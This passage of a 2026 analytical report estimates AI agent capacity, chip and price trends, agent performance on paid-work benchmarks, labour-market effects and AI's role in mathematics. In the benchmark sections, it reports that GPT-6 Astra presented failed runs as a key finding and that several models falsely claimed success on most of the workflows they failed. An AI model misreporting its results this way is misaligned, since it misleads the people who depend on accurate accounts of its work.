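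The agreement between the three methods is less impressive than it looks. The chip calculation counts simultaneous sessions, but the essay defines a digital employee as working 40 hours a week. If demand were spread evenly through the week, the same chips could support 4.2 times as many digital employees, or about 28 million. All three methods also assume that an agent writes 100 tokens a second without pause, which is twelve times the speed Epoch AI's calculation uses for human thought. An agent that spent half its time waiting for other software would need about half as much chip time.

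### How fast capacity and prices are changing

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has a long text in the cache, so it rises with more memory, faster memory and better links between chips. A Russian report on the data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. But when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output, according to the report.

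Growth will probably slow. According to the same report, NVIDIA's move from the H200 to the GB300 increased capacity per chip eightfold in Epoch AI's model, while the move to the Vera Rubin generation should increase it about 2.2-fold. Chip sales also point to a slowdown. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity can't grow faster than sales for long, so its growth should also approach 2.5-fold a year unless sales growth speeds up.

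Prices have changed even faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year (0.53^4 ≈ 0.08). The decline is fastest for new abilities. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports a fall of 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% after two years.

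Better chips explain only a small part of this 13-fold fall in price, since Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year. The rest must come from more efficient models and software, and from competition that lowers profits. Developers may also be tuning their models for well-known benchmarks, in which case the price of useful work has fallen less than 13-fold.

A firm satisfied with last year's quality could therefore run about 13 times as many agents for the same money. Firms that always want the newest model benefit much less, because developers use much of each efficiency gain to make models more capable. The number of frontier agents should grow roughly in line with the amount of hardware, while the number of agents at any fixed level of ability should grow much faster.

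By compounding these trends, 01.me projects 1.4 billion digital employees in 2030 and 72 billion in 2035. Its table has 60 times as many chips in 2035 as in 2026 and models 52 times as efficient, which would raise the number of digital employees from 6.8 million to about 21 billion. Better use of each chip might add another 60%. The essay doesn't explain the rest of the increase, and its long-range figures are best read as an illustration of compound growth.

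### How much of the capacity do agents use?

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, has some of the best public data on actual use. It classifies customers' access keys as agentic, human or mixed, using seven signals such as how often they call tools and how long they pause between requests. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports seven-day averages for August 2026 of 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans. Agents had overtaken humans only in February, and their use had grown 14-fold since then, while human use had grown 2.8-fold.

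But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached text. At each step, an agent resends the record of its earlier steps, and the model retrieves most of it from storage. Excluding cached text, agents used at most 1.1 trillion tokens, less than the human total of 1.4 trillion (which must also include some cached text). The agents' fivefold lead in traffic therefore greatly overstates how much new reading and writing they do. The figures also come from a single platform, OpenRouter, which is popular with developers, and the venture capital firm that publicized them is one of its investors.

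Meta's token use allows a rough count of digital workers at one company. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and estimates that this included about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. If a day's worth of software work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, Meta had the equivalent of 0.125 to 1.25 digital workers per employee, or 11,000 to 106,000 in total. Converting the same tokens at the speed of human thought instead gives about 350,000 digital workers.

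### What companies count as an agent

When companies count their AI agents, they rarely measure tokens or hours. Bob Sternfels, who leads the consultancy McKinsey, said in January 2026 that the firm's workforce of 60,000 consisted of 40,000 people and 20,000 agents. An agent in this sense seems to be a tool set up for a particular job, whether or not it is running. If each agent ran for five minutes a working day, the 20,000 together would match the hours of about 200 full-time employees, compared with 84,000 if they all ran nonstop.

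Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in 2024 that he hoped the company would one day have 50,000 employees and 100 million AI assistants, or 2,000 assistants per employee. Based on Epoch AI's figures, running 100 million frontier agents continuously would take at least 58% of all the AI hardware that memory makers can supply from 2025 through 2027, and possibly three times that entire supply. Huang's goal is plausible only if most of the assistants are idle, run on small models, or aren't deployed until chips are much better.

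The bank Citi forecasts 1.3 billion AI robots by 2035 and 4 billion by 2050. These are physical machines, including self-driving cars and household cleaners, so the totals are little help in estimating how many could do a person's job.

### Demand, memory or power?

Memory is probably the tightest physical limit for the next two years. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron, one of the few companies that make HBM, expects memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. 01.me considers packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, an even tighter limit. Both restrict how many chips can be made, and 01.me ranks electricity as the least restrictive of the four constraints it compares.

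Total power looks less restrictive. Wccftech's reported GB300 result implies 61,400 agents per megawatt, so 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts. That is probably an underestimate, since it allows less than a kilowatt per chip. Even so, it is about three times Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of the power needed by the world's AI chips, which was over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, expects developers to add more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, and suggests that the shortage could move to chips. Delays remain a risk, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build and chips can't run without a powered building.

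It is less clear whether there will be enough paying work, and Epoch AI's own publications support different answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold, and warned of a shortage. It put demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, and supply at 6 billion for medium-length requests. On those estimates, demand could overtake supply within five months or only after three years. Growth in token counts also overstates growth in demand for computation if most of the new tokens are cached, as they are on OpenRouter.

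By October, the worry was that there might be too much hardware. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the projected hardware served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for only 4–8% of the hardware's capacity at current prices. If prices kept falling, customers could afford many more agents, but developers would have to sell far more work to earn the same $1 trillion.

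## How much paid work can AI agents complete today?

Customers will pay for that many agents only if the agents can finish work worth buying. In the test closest to ordinary hiring, agents attempt freelance projects that people have already been paid to do. The best agent now completes about 41% of them to a standard a client would accept, up from 2.5% in October 2025. But when Epoch AI gave six leading models its staff's regular work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee.

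### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the freelance test, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team gathered projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and kept 240 of the projects. They include architectural drawings, animations, audio editing, data analysis and web apps. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

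An agent receives the brief and accompanying files. In the original tests, it could spend up to $30 per project on computing. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent at launch (October 2025) | 2.5% |
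| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The last four scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The rise reflects both better models and stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* combined the two for its mid-2026 results.

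At launch, about 46% of the failed projects looked amateurish and 36% were incomplete. Others had corrupt files or were inconsistent, for example showing a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The few successes mostly involved sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and data retrieval.

The automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 set of drawings, so if agents do best on small projects, their share of the total pay is below 41%. But 100% may be an unfair target, because a second freelancer given the same brief wouldn't always match the first. The projects come from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The team left out work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and work whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

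### The work of one employer

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe how staff mark each result against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A model meets the standard only if it scores 100%, which means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of their results if an employee had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with these two newer models and four others, and again none met the standard.

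The October failures came mostly from poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a chart with far too much information. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI has dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and staff now partly automate that step.

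This is a small test at an unusual employer, but it includes finding out what the job requires, which most tests omit. A rough baseline comes from early 2026, when the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work and the models failed every task. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he gave a 5% chance that an AI could analyse data and write a publishable article about it by the end of the year, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

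A model can score 65% by meeting the easy requirements and missing the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean it is 65% of the way to replacing a worker. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 led AA-Briefcase, a test of 91 office tasks, in mid-2026 although it fully solved only 3% of them. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 earns 66% of the available marks on a later version, but it could still have fully solved few of the tasks.

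### Matching professionals on single assignments

AI models score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, and experienced professionals base each task on something they produced at work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of a police firearms trainer who must write a report for the chief on buying new rifles. Experts compare the model's version with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

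When OpenAI published the first GDPval results in September 2025, the best model won or tied just under half the time. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%. OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, which uses longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on that version while writing 22% fewer tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

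GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks but scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The gap is so large mainly because the tests cover different kinds of work. A GDPval task typically ends in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which language models handle well, while a freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may need a dozen consistent files in formats such as video or 3D models. Estimates of how much paid work AI can do therefore vary widely with the kind of work sampled.

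Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both tests rise. They don't think high scores would show that AI can automate whole professions, because someone has already defined each task and collected everything needed to do it.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's task-length scale, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

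p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one-half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h ÷ 2^(1.39/β). For example, if h is 10 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2 hours, and the chance of success on a 50-hour task is one in five. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs, and the model may finish much faster.

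*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes a few months earlier, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at 4 hours.

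METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to determine the upper limit precisely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

Naam estimates the horizons of newer models from their scores on a general index of ability. At 80% reliability, these estimates are 33 times as long as the real tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, which implies horizons of roughly 9 and 6 hours on METR's scale. The tenfold correction for experts' speed would reduce the gap to three- or fourfold. The rest may arise because ordinary work is messy. Lee points out that real tasks depend on other tasks and other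 people, that their goals change partway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

### Why most of the tasks isn't the whole job

An agent that can do most of a job's tasks may still need a person to do the rest, and small failure rates add up when one task depends on another. Suppose a piece of work has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten steps succeed is

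0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

An agent that looks excellent on any single step therefore fails the whole task four times in ten. To complete the task 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake until the end, but a competent worker checks each step and tries again if it failed. In the next table, the agent gets one retry, with the same 95% chance of success, whenever it notices that a step has failed.

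| Failures the agent notices | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| 20% | 96% | 66% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 89% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

Retrying helps a lot, but only if the agent can detect its failures. Zapier, a company that sells software for automating office work, has tested this on workflows that span several applications. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports that a Claude Opus model wrongly claimed success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. These figures cover whole workflows rather than single steps, but they suggest that the agents were closer to the second row of the table than the third. Newer models finish more of the work. In Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest at 54%, and Fable 5.2 scores 51%, up from 31% for Fable 5.1.

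An agent doesn't need to notice its own mistakes if a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on a program. But the table assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is too optimistic if some steps are beyond the model's ability, because it will fail those however often it tries. Retrying also doesn't help after a step that can't be undone, such as sending a customer the wrong contract.

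Much office work can't be checked automatically, so a person has to check it. Upwork tested AI agents on simple jobs from its platform, both with and without expert feedback. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, agents working alone completed between 4% and 68% of the jobs. Expert feedback raised the completion rate, but it took substantially more time and never made the agents reliable on every kind of job.

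Whether such help is worth the trouble depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, an agent does it acceptably 41% of the time, and a person needs two hours to tell. If the person starts again from scratch after each failure, the average project takes

2 + (0.59 × 10) = 7.9 hours of human time.

The firm saves about a fifth of the work, though it still needs someone who can do the whole project. If checking took more than 4.1 hours, using the agent would save nothing. The saving is larger when that person can repair a failed draft, which may be why agents that rarely finish a job alone can still be very useful.

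Some of these obstacles are likely to shrink quickly. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time, even without any checking. One more model generation could also bring a large improvement, like the jump from 18% to 41% on the Remote Labor Index. The tests can't establish how an agent would handle a job whose tasks nobody has written down.

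### Physical work

These tests cover computer work, which is only one task among many in most jobs, as One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* points out. A nurse also has to lift patients, and an electrician has to reach the wiring. The models are getting better at controlling simulated robots. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65% on the RoboDojo Sim test, compared with 28% for Fable 5.1. But a simulation leaves out worn parts, unexpected obstacles and the consequences of breaking something.

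AI already does some physical work commercially, including driving. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. If a human taxi driver gives two and a half rides an hour over a 40-hour week, those rides would take about 5,000 drivers. Each additional driverless taxi needs a car as well as a copy of the software, so driverless taxis can't multiply as quickly as agents that need only chips.

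## Has AI begun to replace workers or raise output?

AI agents change the economy only when employers give them work. Many employers have started using them, mostly for parts of tasks, and the effect on total employment is still small. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. The clearest warning sign is that employers are hiring far fewer young people for jobs that AI could partly do, though AI may not be the only cause. Programmers produce much more code than they used to, but most executives surveyed in four countries saw no change in their firm's productivity.

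### How much do people use AI at work?

In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, at 7.1% of respondents.

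The one-in-five figure doesn't mean that AI does a fifth of the work, because a person who named one small task counts as much as a person who named ten, and five members of a team could all report the same task. AI did most or all of that task for 10% of the people who design software, and for fewer than 7% of those doing any other task on the list. People saved time in 37% of cases when AI did part of a task, and in 53% when it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

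Official surveys also find that most use is occasional. According to the US Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 24% of people who use AI at work had used it every day in the previous week. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of adults across 62 countries use generative AI for work daily. The figure comes from the latest Economic Outlook by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

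Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from a quarter to more than three-quarters. Goldman Sachs uses the Census Bureau's business survey to put adoption at 25% of US establishments, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Economists also surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, and 78% of the American executives said their firm used some kind of AI, as @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026) reports. Firm size explains part of the difference, because most establishments are small and small firms adopt less. The surveys also ask different questions. Genre and Parpais (2026) find that 67% of firms in France with at least 20 employees use generative AI, including firms that are only experimenting with it.

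### Young workers in exposed jobs

A national employment figure can hide a large change in a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such changes in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up.

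Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose about 10%. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace, but there were 89:

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

This is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

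The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young people who already had exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, and held steady or grew where they mainly use it as a helper. This pattern fits AI as the cause better than it fits a general slump in office work.

France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris found something similar in administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs in more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. Among software developers and engineers in that age group, they fell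 42%. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the loss in exposed occupations at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

Statistics Canada looked for the same pattern and didn't find it. Its study, described in HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI seems most likely to replace people. If AI were the main reason young Canadians struggle to find work, the fall should be larger in the second group of jobs.

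The Bank of Canada reaches a slightly different conclusion about the Canadian job market. It finds that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while job losses and resignations have stayed about the same across the two groups. But its comparison goes back to 2019, so some of the deterioration may predate ChatGPT.

### Could interest rates or overhiring explain it?

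Nobody has assigned AI to employers at random, so researchers have to test rival explanations one at a time. Interest rates are an obvious candidate because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Iscenko and Millet (2026), whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit with raising this objection, call the AI explanation flawed.

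To test this, the Stanford team used existing estimates to compare exposed and unexposed occupations that respond similarly to interest rates. If interest rates had caused the gap, it should have shrunk in this comparison. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth, after this adjustment and others like it.

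| What the comparison holds constant | Relative fall in employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Amount of remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the 8-point gap, although the estimates of that sensitivity come from before 2020 and may not fit office work in 2022. Adjusting for education halves the gap. This may be because something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

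Overhiring is another possible cause, since technology companies recruited heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. But the gap barely changes when the researchers exclude computer occupations, and it is only slightly smaller when they exclude technology firms. The timing also counts against overhiring. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and returned to roughly that level by November 2022. If the decline were only a correction for overhiring, it should have stopped there, but relative employment fell about another 17 points.

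The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients resemble the rest of the economy. They are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points in the ADP records but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The range of uncertainty for the 2-point figure includes zero. The true national effect could be well below 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also don't present the 19% as an estimate of what AI caused.

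The French study also asked firms about their own use of AI. Of about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 said they used it intensively in early 2026, and these had cut back more on hiring young people. But the researchers measured use only in 2026, and the difference in hiring appeared long before that (Alliancy, *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*, 2026). A firm that adopted AI in 2025 can't have cut hiring in 2023 because of it, unless it was planning ahead. The study also found no statistically significant fall in these firms' total employment.

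Canada's data come from a household survey, which can cover the whole economy but has few respondents in any one occupation and age group, so it could miss an effect confined to recent graduates in a few professions. Overhiring is also easier to see in the Canadian data. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs rose above 5% around 2020 and 2021, then dropped to 2.5% in 2022 and 1.9% in 2026. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks firms may simply have hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

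### Layoffs and call centres

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 US layoffs that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count includes announced cuts that may never have happened, and it leaves out jobs that firms left vacant without announcing it, which seem to account for most of the change. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, also notes that some firms blame AI for layoffs that had other causes.

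The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, recorded 38,579 in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI accounted for about 20% of all cuts announced in the first ten months of 2026, but total cuts were 44% lower than in the same months of 2025, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026).

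An OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries compared staff cuts at firms that use AI with cuts at firms that don't. Infobae reports that 11% of employers using AI had reduced their workforce in the past year, compared with 12% of those not using it. Among the AI users that cut staff, 9% said AI played a major part, which amounts to about 1% of all AI-using employers (0.11 × 0.09). Another 24% called it a minor factor.

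A business survey by S&P Global is somewhat more negative. *AI impact on employment 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) found that the share of firms that had cut staff because of AI exceeded the share that had added staff by 5 percentage points. S&P Global's previous report had found a neutral or slightly positive effect. Both surveys count a firm that loses one employee the same as a firm that loses a thousand.

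The effect is easiest to see in call centres, where much of the work is conversation that a chatbot can attempt. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* finds that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls since 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment followed other office employment until ChatGPT appeared. After that, other office employment kept growing while call-centre employment stalled or shrank.

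AI could also be moving this work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that better translation makes it easier to trade labour between countries, so a call centre in a rich country might close because a cheaper one abroad can now serve its customers. That would help to explain why the decline began in rich countries and why US call-centre employment is 39% below its earlier trend by Goldman's estimate, but it can't explain a fall in the worldwide total.

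### More code, fewer extra products

Workers may produce more with AI even if nobody loses a job. This should show up first in programming, because agents are good at it and software companies record every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

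The result shows that AI can double the volume of code without an obvious fall in quality. But the company had made output a target, so developers had a reason to split their work into more, smaller changes. Code is also only one part of a product. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

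A simple calculation shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%) and nothing else changes, a release takes

0.64 + (0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 0.77

of the time it used to, so developers can make about 1.3 times as many releases. The parts of the job that AI hasn't sped up have become a bottleneck. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. Agents that can also review and test would raise this limit, but customers would still have to want the extra software.

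Programming is also the field where output and employment have diverged most clearly. INSEE (2026), the French statistical office, finds that value added in computer programming is rising in both France and the United States, while employment has started to fall. Value added is the value of what an industry produces minus what it buys from others. Automation should produce this pattern, but a recovery from overhiring would look much the same.

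### Has productivity risen?

Most firms haven't noticed a productivity gain from AI. In the survey of 6,000 firms from November 2025 to January 2026, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. On average, they reported that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29%. A few months later, Genre and Parpais found more optimism in France, where 31% of the firms using generative AI said they had already seen gains. These answers are executives' impressions, and many of the executives had little experience with AI. On average, the executives used it for about an hour and a half a week.

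The OECD estimates that AI that firms have already adopted could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to multifactor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Nairametrics reports that this potential gain is not yet fully visible in economic data, because firms are still reorganizing their work around AI. An employee who drafts a report in half the time adds nothing to output if the report then waits a week for approval.

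Official figures for US GDP growth may also be too low. NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States but has other companies make them, mostly in Asia. Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that US statistics miss most of the income NVIDIA generates at home. It estimates that the statistics have understated GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points and that the error could reach 2 points by 2028.

A correction would raise measured productivity, since it would add output without adding hours worked. But the increase would be weak evidence that AI makes its users more productive, because NVIDIA earns this income by selling chips to companies building data centres. Spending on AI computing infrastructure has doubled to 1.4% of US GDP. An economy can grow quickly while it builds machines, even if they turn out to be less useful than the buyers hoped.

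### How fast is automation going?

Several of these sources allow a rough estimate of the share of work that AI takes over each year, though none measures it. IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 15 million US workers, or 9%, over ten years. That implies a workforce of about 167 million, the figure used in the table to convert US job losses into annual rates.

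Goldman Sachs has also modelled AI's effect on total employment, including jobs that firms never created. *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* estimated that AI had lowered monthly job growth by about 16,000, and Fortune (2026) reported a later figure of 11,000.

If AI saves 1% of all working hours at little cost, and wages make up about 60% of production costs, productivity rises by about 0.6%. Dividing the OECD's range of productivity estimates by 0.6 therefore gives the share of hours AI could be saving.

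| Evidence | Basis | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI (Goldman Sachs) | 208,000 in three and a half years | 0.04% of US workers |
| Job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 (Challenger) | 142,393 in 11 months | 0.09% of US workers |
| Slower job growth (Goldman Sachs) | 11,000 to 16,000 jobs a month | About 0.1% of US workers |
| Executives' forecast for 2026–2028 | 0.7% of jobs in three years | 0.2% of jobs in four countries |
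| Displacement forecast (Goldman Sachs) | 9% in ten years | 0.9% of US workers |
| Potential productivity gain (OECD) | 0.2 to 0.6 points a year | 0.3–1% of working hours |
| Call centres (Revelio Labs) | 5.3% since December 2023 | About 2% of call-centre jobs |

The job figures are probably too low as a measure of automation, because AI can take over some of a worker's tasks while the worker stays in the job and does other things. The working-hours figure is more relevant to the labour claim, but it is a potential gain that firms may not have achieved. A reasonable guess is that AI is taking over between 0.1% and 1% of paid work a year.

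For AI to do half of today's paid work within ten years, it would have to take over an average of 5% of that work each year, which is 5 to 50 times the current rate. Even call centres are shrinking at less than half the required rate. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may be *able* to automate all white-collar work before 2028, but these numbers might not change immediately, since firms might take years to put that ability to use.

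At a constant 0.5% a year, AI would need a century to take over half of today's work. If that rate doubled every year, AI would pass the halfway mark in the seventh year. So far the signs of acceleration are mixed. The employment gap for young Americans grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months, which is far from doubling. Job cuts that employers attribute to AI have grown much faster, with about twice as many in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the previous three years combined. However, these figures are also the most affected by what employers choose to announce.

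## How much scientific research does AI do today?

AI has had more dramatic results in research than in paid work. In 2026 it settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But these few results don't show how much of the world's research AI does. That could be measured by the proportion of papers that used AI, the proportion of results AI found, the proportion of researchers' hours it replaced, or how much it sped up progress in a field. These measures can differ widely. For example, if every chemist used a chatbot only to correct the English in their papers, AI would have contributed to 100% of chemistry papers without finding any of the results.

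Researchers have reasonable counts of the papers that involve AI and partial counts of the results it has helped produce, but they can do little more than guess how many hours of research AI does or how much it changes the pace of research. The evidence is best in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within days.

### How a computer checks a proof

Most of the important AI proofs of 2026 come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check step by step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, starting from basic axioms. A language model can write a convincing argument with a gap in it, but the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel could have bugs too, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages,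 because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the famous problem or only resembles it. People have to read the statement and its definitions to confirm this, which is far less work than reading the proof.

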